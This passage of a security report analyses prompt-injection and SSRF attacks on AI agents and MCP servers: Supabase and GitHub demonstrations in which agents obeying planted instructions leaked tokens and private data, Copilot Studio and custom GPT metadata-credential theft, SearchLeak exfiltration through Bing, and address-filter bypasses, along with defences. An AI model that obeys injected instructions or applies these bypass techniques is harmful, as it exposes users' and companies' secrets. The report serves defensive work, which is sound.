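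**Marking query results as untrusted.** Supabase's server surrounds the results of each query with a warning to the model not to follow any instructions in them. The company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and found that such measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Supabase still describes the warning as "not foolproof" in its documentation.

In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a Postgres user that cannot write, and disables its other tools for making changes. This would have stopped the agent from posting the tokens in the ticket, whatever the model requested. But the agent could still have read them and sent them out through any other tool that can transmit data, including one from a different MCP server. Willison says read-only mode removes one of the three conditions, but he still sees an "enormous risk" in giving an agent read access to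 a database.

A Supabase account can hold several projects, each with its own database. One setting **limits an agent to a single project**, so it cannot reach the others. This would not have helped here, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

Developers can switch off groups of tools they don't need, such as those for deploying code or managing the account, which reduces the damage an agent can do elsewhere. However, the agent can both read tickets and steal tokens with `execute_sql`, which runs any query the model writes. A developer who kept that tool would still have been vulnerable.

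Supabase also advises developers to approve each tool call by hand. It warns that they will tire of doing so, and that part of a request may be off-screen when they approve it.

Supabase's main recommendation is never to connect an agent to production data. A development database with invented or disguised records gives an attacker little to steal, even if every other measure fails. This is the strongest advice on the list, but the solo developers Supabase describes are the least likely to follow it because they have no separate development database. For them, a connection that cannot read the table of secrets would be a more realistic improvement.

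### The same pattern on GitHub

On 26 May 2025, several weeks before Willison wrote about Supabase, the security company Invariant Labs published a similar demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. They connected the desktop version of Claude to the account through GitHub's MCP server, with access to both the public and private repositories.

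The researchers planted their instructions in an issue on the public project. The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public project, where anyone could read the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

By default, Claude asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time.

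The agent had too much access in both cases. With Supabase, it used a role exempt from the database's rules. On GitHub, it had no such exemption, but the owner was entitled to read the private repositories and to create pull requests on the public one, so GitHub had no reason to refuse any single request. The harm came from the agent reading something private and then writing it somewhere public.

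Invariant Labs therefore says GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server. It proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that started with the public game could not open a private repository. The published rule compares the repository named in each tool call with the one named before. A company using it would have to handle search tools separately, because some of GitHub's search tools take the repository's name as part of a free-text query, or search more widely when no repository is named.

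A token restricted to the public repository would give the same protection more simply. Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing rules like the one it proposes, objects that token permissions are rigid and limit what an agent can do. That objection is fair for a developer who moves between projects all day, but it has little force for an agent that sorts bug reports on one public project.

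### What the two products offer now

GitHub has since added several controls. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain recognisable secrets, such as access tokens. It said this would not stop leaks of other data, so a salary or a plan to move abroad would still get through.

In December, GitHub (2025) added filters, on by default, that remove hidden text from issues and pull requests. The filters do not remove instructions written in plain view. GitHub also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which hides from the agent any content on public repositories written by people without push access, the right to change the project's code. This directly addresses the planted issue, but it has a considerable drawback for public projects, because their maintainers often want the agent to read bug reports from outsiders.

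Lockdown mode may also have gaps. In its June instructions, GitHub (2026) names the tools the mode affects, which read individual issues, pull requests and their comments. The tool that lists a repository's issues is not among them, although Invariant Labs' agent found the planted text by going through such a list. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records a separate flaw in lockdown mode on shared servers. The server ran every later user's access checks with the first user's credentials.

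Read-only mode would have prevented the pull request, but developers have to turn it on. GitHub's default tools for repositories, issues and pull requests are enough to carry out the demonstration.

The token matters more than the choice of tools. GitHub's older "classic" tokens have a `repo` scope, which covers all the public and private repositories their owner can use. GitHub's instructions list `repo` in their advice on minimum scopes, and also recommend separate tokens for different projects. Developers can restrict the newer fine-grained tokens to chosen repositories. Since January, GitHub (2026) has hidden tools that a classic token lacks the scope to use. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool, but its API rejects requests that the token does not permit.

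Supabase now hosts its own MCP server. The company recommends read-only mode and limiting access to one project, and it includes both settings in the server address that developers copy from its dashboard or documentation. The server does not require these settings, so a developer who enters the address without them gets a connection that can write to the database and reach every project in the account.

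Supabase has been slower to introduce narrower tokens. In September 2025 it said it was working on tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. It began offering scoped tokens to a small group of users on 10 August 2026, but said they did not yet work with the MCP server. Anyone who needed a token for that server still had to create one with the full rights of their account. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* says that new tokens made in the dashboard are now scoped by default, and gives the example of a token that can read one project's database. Even that token would be too broad for reviewing tickets if it could read the table of secrets.

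Supabase publishes another MCP server that works through PostgREST, a program that exposes a database as a web API and applies the caller's permissions. The company describes it as a way to use an application's existing permissions and row-level rules. If the developer's agent had connected this way, with the role of a support employee, the database would have refused to return the tokens. The agent could still have read every ticket that employee was allowed to see, so an attacker might have obtained other customers' messages.

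## Copilot Studio and custom GPTs: web request tools that reached internal cloud addresses

In the Supabase demonstration, the developer gave the agent a powerful key, but a tool that makes web requests can gain access without one, because many internal systems accept any request from inside their network. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and OpenAI's custom GPTs, which both let the person building an agent define web requests, had this weakness. In each case, a researcher pointed such a request at an address inside the vendor's cloud and got back credentials.

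### Why a request from inside the network carries authority

Suppose the retailer's support agent has a tool that fetches a supplier's web page and returns the text. The tool runs on a server in the retailer's network, which also holds a stock-control page. That page has no login because the firewall blocks requests from outside the network. But if an outsider can make the tool fetch the page, the request comes from the retailer's own server, so the firewall lets it through and the page's contents appear in the agent's answer.

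This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), and the server is a confused deputy. The attacker needs no password because internal services trust the server based on its position in the network. Developers cannot remove the feature from an application that combines data from outside services, since it has to send requests to them. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* explains that developers often block internal addresses instead, and that attackers look for ways around the block.

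### What a cloud metadata service returns

The metadata service's address is often the most valuable internal address to an attacker on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The service issues temporary credentials to programs while they run, for instance to open a database, so developers don't have to write credentials into the code and risk leaking them. Amazon and Microsoft both place it at 169.254.169.254, which programs can reach only from the machine itself.

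The service also returns details such as the machine's name, size, disks and network settings. According to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*, the service does not authenticate callers and is open to every process on the machine. This includes any tool running there that fetches web pages.

An attacker who controls such a tool can use it to steal and spend a credential:

1. The attacker makes the server request an access token for a particular service, such as the API through which customers manage their Azure resources.
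2. The metadata service returns a token for the machine's managed identity, an account that Azure attaches to the machine.
3. The attacker adds the token to requests of their own. These requests now carry the machine's authority.
4. The attacker lists the resources that the identity can reach, then reads or changes them.

The damage depends on the identity's permissions, but customers can also limit where a credential works. The AWS guide *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* recommends rules that stop a machine's credentials from working anywhere else.

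Unlike the lead-form attacks on Agentforce, this technique has known victims. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* lists the breach at the bank Capital One among several high-profile cases. Microsoft estimates that such flaws have affected hundreds of companies and millions of people across the industry.

### Copilot Studio: from a redirect to a database

Tenable used Copilot Studio for its travel agent, and Capsule found ShareLeak in the same product. A builder can specify key phrases that trigger an action when a user types them. In 2024, Tenable's Evan Grant found that one such action was a web request, for which the builder chose the address and headers. Headers are labelled lines at the start of a request that carry extra information, such as an access token.

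A direct request to the metadata service failed, and so did requests that disguised its address. The researchers then pointed the action at their own server, which replied with a redirect, a standard response that sends the requesting program to another address, in this case the metadata service's. Copilot Studio had blocked that address when a builder entered it, but followed a redirect to it. Tenable had recently used the same method against three other Microsoft products.

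Azure's metadata service rejects any request with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which normally shows that a program has passed on someone else's request. Copilot Studio added this header automatically, but its editor accepted line breaks inside a header's value. Because a blank line marks the end of the headers, the researchers added line breaks to push `X-Forwarded-For` into the request body, which the metadata service ignored.

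The researchers obtained a token for Azure's management API and used it to find an internal instance of Cosmos DB, Microsoft's hosted database service, and retrieve its master keys. A firewall restricted the database to Microsoft's own network addresses, but Copilot Studio's requests came from one of those addresses. When the researchers sent their database request through the same web request action, the database accepted it.

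Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) describes "apparent read/write access" to the database. Customers shared this infrastructure, so damage to it could have affected many of them. But Tenable tested from several customer accounts and found no other customer's data immediately accessible. The researchers could also reach other machines on the local network.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and registered it as CVE-2024-38206. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024), lists a CVSS score of 8.5 from Microsoft and 6.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Only Microsoft's score accounts for harm beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data. Tenable's findings support the higher score, because the token gave access to a separate database with keys that permitted writing. The GCVE record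 lists no known exploitation.

Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and lists Copilot Studio as affected until 31 July. Microsoft fixed the service in every region, so customers didn't have to install anything.

The general way to prevent the redirect problem is to check each new address before following it. The same mistake reappeared in 2026 in Open WebUI, a chat interface that companies can run themselves, where any logged-in user could supply an image address that redirected to an internal one. Corgea, a security company, recommends turning off automatic redirects, then validating every address in the chain. The initial check can still interpret an address incorrectly, a problem that also affects MCP servers.

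Microsoft could also have made the stolen token useless by giving the machine that sent customers' web requests an identity without permissions. Copilot Studio may have needed the database for its own work, but Microsoft could have run customers' requests on a separate machine without access to it. This protection would hold even if another bug later let a request reach an internal address.

### Custom GPTs: a token from OpenAI's cloud

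A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose. In a section called Actions, the builder describes an outside API that the custom GPT can call. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, was building one when he found that OpenAI did not properly validate the addresses that builders supplied.

Krut reached Azure's metadata service by using a redirect and a header he had set as the custom GPT's builder. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reported in November 2025 that he had obtained an access token for ChatGPT's Azure identity. That token could have given him access to the cloud infrastructure OpenAI used.

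Tenable used its token to reach a database and showed that the keys worked, whereas the reported evidence on OpenAI shows only that Krut obtained a token. Outsiders do not know the permissions of the identity behind that token, so they cannot tell whether it would have given access to customer data, a few harmless settings or nothing of interest. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly after Krut reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws.

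### The metadata services' own defences

Both researchers had to satisfy a check by the metadata service. Azure requires the header `Metadata: true` and, as Tenable found, refuses requests that carry the forwarding header. The required header is publicly known, but it stops attackers who control only the address, because they cannot add a header to the request and a redirect does not supply one.

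Amazon's original metadata service has no such requirement, so a simple request to the right address is enough. In 2019, Amazon introduced a second version, IMDSv2, which requires a secret session token. A program gets the token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites and browsers seldom use, and must then include it in a header when requesting metadata or credentials. IMDSv2 also refuses to issue tokens in response to requests that have the forwarding header.

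In *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, Amazon argued that a fixed header protects only against attackers who control just the address. It had found many SSRF flaws that also let attackers set headers. Amazon was promoting its own design, but Copilot Studio and custom GPTs support its criticism because both let builders define headers.

The table shows what each service would do if a fetch tool reached it without adding the forwarding header:

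| What the attacker controls | Amazon, version 1 | Azure's required header | Amazon's IMDSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | Returns credentials | Refuses | Refuses |
| Address and headers | Returns credentials | Returns credentials | Refuses, because no PUT request has obtained a session token |
| Address, headers and request type, with the replies visible | Returns credentials | Returns credentials | Returns credentials after two requests |

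If a tool always adds the forwarding header and the attacker cannot remove it, Azure's service and IMDSv2 both refuse in every row.

Amazon said that IMDSv2 stops the vast majority of the real flaws it analyzed. That is plausible for ordinary websites, where SSRF is usually an accident and gives the attacker little control over the request. Agent builders offer that control as a feature, so IMDSv2 is least able to stop their tools. For example, users of LibreChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT, can give agents actions with various request types and custom headers, according to *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

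MITRE (2025) recorded that a logged-in user could direct LibreChat's actions to cloud metadata services, and that version 0.8.1-rc2 fixed this. In January, GCVE's *LibreChat is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery due to missing restrictions* (2026) listed a related flaw in that version, which by default let agents contact any service.

IMDSv2 also helps only where customers have switched off version 1, because an attacker will otherwise use the weaker version. AWS (2023) made IMDSv2 the only option for machines that customers launch through its console's quick-start menu, but many older machines still accept both versions. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, customers had enforced IMDSv2 on 32% of Amazon machines in 2024. By 2025 they had enforced it on one in two, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

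Microsoft has since added a stronger defence, the Metadata Security Protocol, and announced its general availability in November 2025 (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). A small program on the machine identifies which software sent each metadata request and signs the request if that software is on an allowlist. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests, and an attacker who can write any header still cannot produce the signature.

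This protocol is optional, and Microsoft explains that even after a customer turns it on, all software on the machine can still reach the metadata service until the customer writes a narrower allowlist. The allowlist also applies to programs, regardless of whose instructions they carry out. If the web request tool runs inside a program that legitimately needs credentials, a forged request will come from an approved program and receive a signature. Developers therefore need to run the tool as a separate program and leave it off the list.

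### A malicious builder or a misled agent

Tenable and Krut both acted as malicious builders, writing the request into the agent's configuration themselves. Neither attack relied on prompt injection, so a model immune to it would have given no protection. The potential victims were the vendors that ran the requests and any customers who shared the affected infrastructure. A company that hosts other people's agents therefore has to treat every builder as a possible attacker.

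An injected instruction could make an agent send the same request even if its builder meant no harm. For example, the retailer's agent might read a web page containing an instruction to fetch an internal address. If the tool accepts any address the model gives it, the retailer's server would send the request. Neither researcher demonstrated this.

The attack would also be harder for an outsider than for a builder. A model can fill in only the arguments the tool defines, and a plain page-fetching tool takes an address but no headers. Azure's metadata service and Amazon's IMDSv2 require headers, so they would block the request for credentials, although Amazon's IMDSv1 would not. The attacker would also need a way to get the result out, unless they were the person chatting with the agent.

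Internal web pages are an easier target than the metadata service because many of them require neither a login nor a special header. A company whose agents only fetch pages should therefore not rely on the metadata service's checks, and should also block the tool's server from connecting to internal addresses it doesn't need.

### SearchLeak: a trusted server as the way out

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed an attack in which an injected instruction led to a server-side request, but the request went outward rather than to an internal address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click on a link could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot's search service for businesses, which finds emails, meetings and files that an employee is allowed to see.

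1. The attacker sends the employee a link to the genuine Microsoft search page. The link contains a search query, and the attacker has written instructions there.
2. The employee clicks. Copilot runs the query as a prompt, finds an email and takes its subject line.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose address contains the subject line. Microsoft's safeguard turns such image code into harmless text, but only once the answer is complete. The browser has already requested the image while the answer was still appearing.
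4. As in ForcedLeak, an allowlist limits where the browser may load images from. The image address therefore points to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which is on the list.
5. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture to analyse. Its server fetches that address, which belongs to the attacker and includes the subject line. The attacker reads it in their log.

Varonis classes the last step as SSRF because the attacker chose where Bing's server sent its request. But the attacker exploited Bing's place on Copilot's allowlist and did not need anything from Bing's internal network. Bing contacted a public address, so a block on internal addresses, which should have protected Copilot Studio, would have made no difference here. Slack's link previews leaked data in SalesBleed in much the same way.

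The demonstration extracted an email's subject line, which can be enough to compromise an account if the line contains a login code. Varonis says the method could also expose email contents, meeting details and files in the company's SharePoint and OneDrive storage. This is because Copilot can read whatever the employee can, although each web address can carry only a limited amount of text.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42824, rates the flaw critical but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5, partly because the attack needs a click. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). When Microsoft published the record on 4 June, it had fully mitigated the flaw, knew of no exploitation and required no action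 from customers.

The attack needed every step to work, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Varonis recommends sanitizing output before the browser displays any of it. It also advises companies to review their allowlists for domains that fetch URLs supplied by users. Checking who owns each domain is not enough, because Microsoft owned Bing and Bing's image search worked as designed. A browser policy can allow specific paths on a domain instead of the whole domain. A policy that allowed only the paths where Copilot's images are stored would have blocked the request to Bing's image search.

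## MCP servers that fetch any address they are given

Microsoft and OpenAI each protected all their customers at once by fixing one central service. MCP servers are harder to fix because they are separate programs that companies, governments and hobbyists write and run. Any server with a tool that fetches web addresses needs its own protection against SSRF, and during 2026 researchers kept finding servers without it.

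### Five reports from one researcher

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported the flaw to Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

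Google's server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, can also call ordinary web APIs. The developer sets the API's address, and the model fills in details such as part of the path. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains that a crafted path could make the API reply with a redirect, which the Toolbox followed without checking where it led. The request could then end at an internal address, even though the model apparently could not name another server. Google registered the flaw as CVE-2026-14540, rated it 8.0 and listed versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. Its fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

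JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. The AWS project from which JPMorgan adapted the code never fetched URLs supplied by callers, so JPMorgan's developers introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin, the source for these details, rates it as medium severity.

DINUM's server gives agents access to France's open-data platform. It fetched URLs supplied with the data, so an attacker might not have needed to talk to the agent. Weaviate's fix was the simplest of those described. One of its modules only needs Google's APIs, so Weaviate restricted it to Google's API hosts.

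### A structural cause or an ordinary mistake

In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the cause was structural. He predicted that, if he was right, teams that shared no code and no owner would all produce the same flaw. After the five reports, he wrote that his argument had "stopped being a guess".

He gives his reasoning in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), which expired on 3 December without becoming a standard. A model chooses the arguments sent to an MCP server, and anyone who can get text in front of the model can influence the choice, but the server's developer tends to assume that a trustworthy program has vetted them. Mohiuddin overstates the problem when he adds that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. It has firm rules on access tokens,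 though they do not cover the addresses a tool fetches.

The prediction came true, but it is a weak test, because ordinary coding error predicts the same thing. Programmers working independently have made this mistake in websites for many years, and PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API, open to the same flaws as any other. The flaw also occurs in AI software outside MCP. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the makers of Laravel, a framework for building web applications, fixed an AI toolkit whose server fetched file addresses from chat users without validating them. Mohiuddin was also looking for this particular flaw, and we can infer little from his five finds about how common it is without knowing how many servers he examined.

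Copied code could also explain some of the repetition. Mohiuddin's proposal cites public reports of SSRF in a page-fetching server from MCP's own collection of examples, which other developers may well have used as a model. But copying cannot explain JPMorgan's case, because the AWS original did not have the flaw.

The security company TrendAI catalogued 4,982 security issues in 2,259 MCP servers and found that different kinds, such as unrestricted file access and missing authentication, often occurred together. It attributes this to poor basic security practice across the field, not to isolated slips. This offers some support for a broader cause, but the finding is about the servers' developers and does not show that the protocol led them into error.

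MCP creates many more occasions for this mistake, though it probably does not cause it. The security company Bishop Fox notes in *Otto Support* that fetching content is among the most common things MCP servers do. MCP also makes the mistake easier to exploit. A server that only a company's own agent can call would once have been fairly safe, but prompt injection lets a stranger choose the address through that agent. Telling developers to be careful is unlikely to be enough when so many small teams are involved. A shared library that performs the checks, or a network that makes them less important, would help more.

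Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) claims that attackers can enter through one agent protocol and gain further powers through another. The five fixes are not evidence for this, because exploiting the flaws they addressed did not require a second protocol.

### MarkItDown and servers that listen only locally

Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents into Markdown, a plain text format that models read easily. Its MCP server has one tool, which converts the document at a given address. In January 2026 the security company BlueRock showed that the tool accepted any address, including that of an internal web page. If the server ran on an Amazon machine that still allowed the older metadata service, an attacker could obtain the machine's credentials, according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*. Bishop Fox adds that the tool would read files from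 the server's disk.

Petri reports that Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading the scenario posed no significant risk, because it required a user to deliberately use the feature "outside its intended design". OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* quotes a similar earlier reply about file reading, in which Microsoft said that the server has no more privileges than the user who starts it and by default accepts connections only from the same machine. The project's documentation, reproduced by Socket, acknowledges that the server has no authentication and recommends keeping the same-machine default.

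This is a good answer to the danger from strangers on the network, who cannot connect, but a much less convincing one to prompt injection. The user's agent runs on the same machine and has permission to call the server, so a planted instruction could make it request an internal page without the user deliberately misusing anything. The damage would usually be smaller than in BlueRock's example because a laptop has no cloud metadata service, but the laptop may well have access to the company's internal websites.

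### mcp-atlassian: an address taken from a request header

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores a company's documents. mcp-atlassian, an independent open-source project with more than four million downloads, is the most popular MCP server for running locally with these products. In February 2026 Pluto Security found two flaws in it that together let an attacker take over the machine it ran on.

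CVE-2026-27826 was an SSRF flaw in how the server got the address of the company's Jira site. The operator normally sets this address when installing the server, but the server also accepted a different one from a header in any incoming request, without checking it. Validating every tool argument would not have prevented this, because the address was not a tool argument.

Operators can run mcp-atlassian as a network service. In that mode it listened on all network interfaces by default, which means that other machines could connect to it, and it did not ask them to log in. The attack worked as follows:

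1. An attacker on the same network, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, finds the server and connects.
2. The attacker sends a header that names their own machine as the Atlassian site. The server directs its Jira and Confluence requests there.
3. The attacker calls the tool for uploading attachments and names a private file, such as one holding cloud credentials. The server reads the file and sends it to the fake site.
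4. The attacker calls the tool for downloading attachments. The fake site supplies the contents, and the attacker chooses where on the disk the server saves them. This is the second flaw, CVE-2026-27825.
5. By overwriting a script that runs when the user opens a terminal, the attacker gets the machine to execute their code.

Pluto rated the SSRF 8.2 and the file-writing flaw 9.1. None of the steps involves a model. Pluto considered prompt injection a less attractive route because it works only if the model follows the injected instructions.

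The file tools also had more access than they needed. A tool that attaches documents to a Jira ticket can work from one folder, but these could read and write anywhere the server's account could. If the developers had confined them to one folder, an attacker could still have used the SSRF to send requests into the company's network, but could not have stolen credentials from elsewhere on the disk or replaced the startup script.

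Pluto first contacted the project on 10 February, and the fixed version, 0.17.0, came out on 24 February. It keeps downloaded attachments within a set folder, checks the destination of requests and lets operators add a domain allowlist. Pluto had seen no attacks by the time it published. It warned that a popular download site still offered an outdated copy, so users who updated from there remained vulnerable.

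If mcp-atlassian had listened only on the local machine, that alone would have blocked the attack from the café. Akamai found that an MCP server for databases on Alibaba's cloud also listened on all interfaces by default.

### How address filters fail

Many servers do have a filter for internal addresses. Some ranges of numerical addresses are reserved for private networks, and another, called loopback, always refers to the machine itself. A filter that refuses these ranges is harder to write than it seems because the same address can appear in a URL in many forms.

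The small project mcp-fetch-server had a function meant to recognise private addresses, but the program passed it the whole URL instead of the hostname, the part that names the server. A whole URL never looks like a numerical address, so the function let everything through. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) gives a workaround that changes only what the program passes to the function. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65513* (2025) lists version 1.0.2 and earlier as affected, and version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw.

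Almost a year later, on 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another SSRF flaw in version 1.1.0, so anyone who had updated promptly after the first flaw was still exposed. The flaw was in the new checks, the functions that validate the URL and the IP address it resolves to. Only one assessor has scored its severity, at 9.2, and there is no known exploitation. Version 1.2.0 fixes it.

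A filter that checks only the hostname, without resolving it through DNS, cannot tell which address the name leads to. The developers of ckan-mcp-server, which searches open-data portals, had already fixed one SSRF flaw by blocking numerical addresses. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) described a way around that fix. The filter refused the name `localhost` but accepted other names for the same machine, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56296 · Npm · @Aborruso/Ckan-Mcp-Server*. The new fix included a longer list of forbidden names, but such a list cannot include every domain that an attacker might register and point at an internal address.

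**Bracketed IPv6 addresses.** Unlike IPv4 addresses such as 192.0.2.1, IPv6 addresses contain colons, so URLs enclose them in square brackets. Some URL parsers leave the brackets on when they return the hostname. If the filter passes that hostname to a function that expects a bare address, the function does not recognise it as an address, and the filter may treat it as a harmless name.

The IPv4 address 192.0.2.1 can be written in IPv6 as `::ffff:192.0.2.1`, and a parser may then rewrite the last part in hexadecimal, as `::ffff:c000:201`. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* describes how the filter in auth-fetch-mcp looked for the four decimal numbers and so did not detect loopback addresses that the parser had rewritten.

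The MCP Registry, an official directory of MCP servers, correctly checked addresses at the moment of connection. But its blocklist relied on the programming language's built-in categories, which did not cover several IPv6 ranges, according to OSV's *MCP Registry*. Some of those ranges can carry an embedded IPv4 address. Corgea notes that the attack also works only if the network delivers traffic to those addresses, and that another MCP server, n8n-mcp, had the same kind of flaw.

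### The order of checks

Suppose the retailer's agent has a tool that fetches pages from `supplier.example`. The tool should carry out these checks in order:

1. **Parse the URL.** Use the same parser as the program that will send the request, and refuse any address that does not begin with `http` or `https`. This also rules out local files.
2. **Match the hostname against the allowlist.** Compare the complete name, because `supplier.example.attacker.example` belongs to someone else.
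3. **Resolve the name** into numerical addresses through DNS.
4. **Reject private ranges**, along with loopback, the range that contains the cloud metadata service and other reserved ranges. Convert any IPv4 address in IPv6 form before comparing it.
5. **Connect to the address that passed the check.** Do not look the name up again.
6. **Repeat after every redirect**, starting from step 1 with the new URL.

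Google's Toolbox failed at step 6. A tool that must be able to open any public web page cannot use a domain allowlist, so it depends entirely on the other steps.

Step 5 prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a domain's owner changes the address it resolves to between lookups. When the tool checks `attacker.example`, the attacker's DNS server returns a harmless public address, which passes. The tool then hands the URL to its HTTP library, which looks up the name again before connecting. This time the attacker's server returns an internal address, and the library connects to it without checking it.

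The fix for mcp-atlassian may have left this gap. The checking function that Pluto published resolves the hostname and returns either an approval or an error message, but not the address it approved. Unless other code makes the HTTP library use the approved address, the library has to look up the hostname again. An operator who turns on the optional domain allowlist is better protected, because an attacker does not control the DNS answers for the company's own Jira site.

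An attacker can also use DNS rebinding to reach an MCP server through a user's web browser. The user opens a malicious page, and the attacker then changes the page's domain to point to the user's own machine. The browser still treats the local MCP server as part of the same website, so a script on the page can send it requests. This can defeat a server that relies on listening only locally, as MarkItDown does. A server can prevent this by rejecting requests without an expected hostname. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* reports that Google's Toolbox had no setting for this before version 0.25.0. Google added one, but to avoid breaking existing installations, it accepts every hostname by default and prints a warning.

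### A network with no route to internal services

A company can also run the fetch tool on a network, or in an isolated container, that has no access to internal services. Bishop Fox points out that SSRF then gives the attacker nothing useful, even if the address checks fail. The network does not have to interpret the URL, because every name, redirect and unusual spelling has been resolved to an IP address before the request reaches it.

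| What the attacker tries | Check of the hostname's text | Resolve and check, then connect by name | Resolve and check, then connect to that address | No route to internal services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain that points to an internal address | Fails | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| An IPv4 address in IPv6 form | Fails unless the filter recognises the form | Fails unless the filter recognises the form | Fails unless the filter recognises the form | Stops it if the rules cover IPv6 |
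| A DNS answer that changes after the check | Fails | Fails | Stops it | Stops it |
| A redirect to an internal address | Fails unless the tool checks again | Fails unless the tool checks again | Fails unless the tool checks again | Stops it |
| A request that carries data to the attacker's public server | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails unless outgoing traffic has an allowlist |

Even with this control, the company has to block the metadata service explicitly, because the cloud machine itself can reach it. The tool can also still reach other programs in its container, which is a reason to run it in a container of its own.

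Some tools need to reach an internal service. An MCP server for a Jira site inside the company network needs a route to that site, but the network rules can allow it to reach only that machine. The reason to restrict outgoing traffic as well is the route in the last row of the table, which data took through Bing's server in SearchLeak.

The address checks are still worth having, since network rules can contain mistakes too. But developers have to get the checks right in every tool and after every update, whereas one network rule can cover all the tools on a machine.

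### How common the flaw is

BlueRock examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and called 36.7% of them potentially vulnerable to SSRF, according to Elusive Thoughts (2026), a personal security blog. That would be roughly 2,570 servers. Others tend to drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the result. Bishop Fox writes of "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers", and an apparently unofficial copy of BlueRock's MCP Trust Registry says 36.7% "are vulnerable".

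The registry describes its method as "code-level evaluations". Reading code can show that a tool passes an address from its caller to a function that sends requests, with no visible check in between, but not whether anyone runs the server, who can reach it or what is on its network. An unchecked fetch tool would count the same on an isolated machine as beside a bank's internal systems. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many developers left out the check, but not of how many companies an attacker could break into.

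Another survey gives a reason for caution about automated findings. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to look for flaws in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories, and only 4.1% of those flagged were exploitable. It would be wrong to apply that rate to BlueRock's figure, because the two projects used different methods and a missing address check may be easier to identify than other flaws. In October 2026, researchers reported 253 verified flaws in 118 MCP servers (Divya, 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*). Verification makes that count more reliable, but a count of flawed servers does not by itself give a rate.

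### Evidence of real attacks

Attackers have exploited server-side request forgery (SSRF) in AI software. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 August 2026 that attackers were using a critical flaw, CVE-2026-64849, to steal credentials and other secrets through MLflow, an open-source platform that companies use to track machine-learning experiments and manage models. The flaw let attackers make MLflow send requests to internal addresses. They did not need prompt injection because they could exploit the software directly.

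There is no comparable evidence for fetch tools in MCP servers. The records for Google's Toolbox and mcp-fetch-server list no exploitation. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The first MCP flaw to enter it, on 2 September 2026, was a failed authentication check in the software LiteLLM, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026).

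The MLflow attacks are still a good reason to repair MCP servers before such evidence appears. They show that attackers look for this mistake in AI software and know how to use the credentials it exposes. Attackers could target an MCP server directly in the same way if it accepts connections from the internet without a login. If only the company's agent can reach the server, an attacker would first have to mislead the model or get into the network. That is harder, but the attacks on Agentforce and mcp-atlassian showed that it is possible.

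## ServiceNow: an agent interface that accepted an email address as proof of identity

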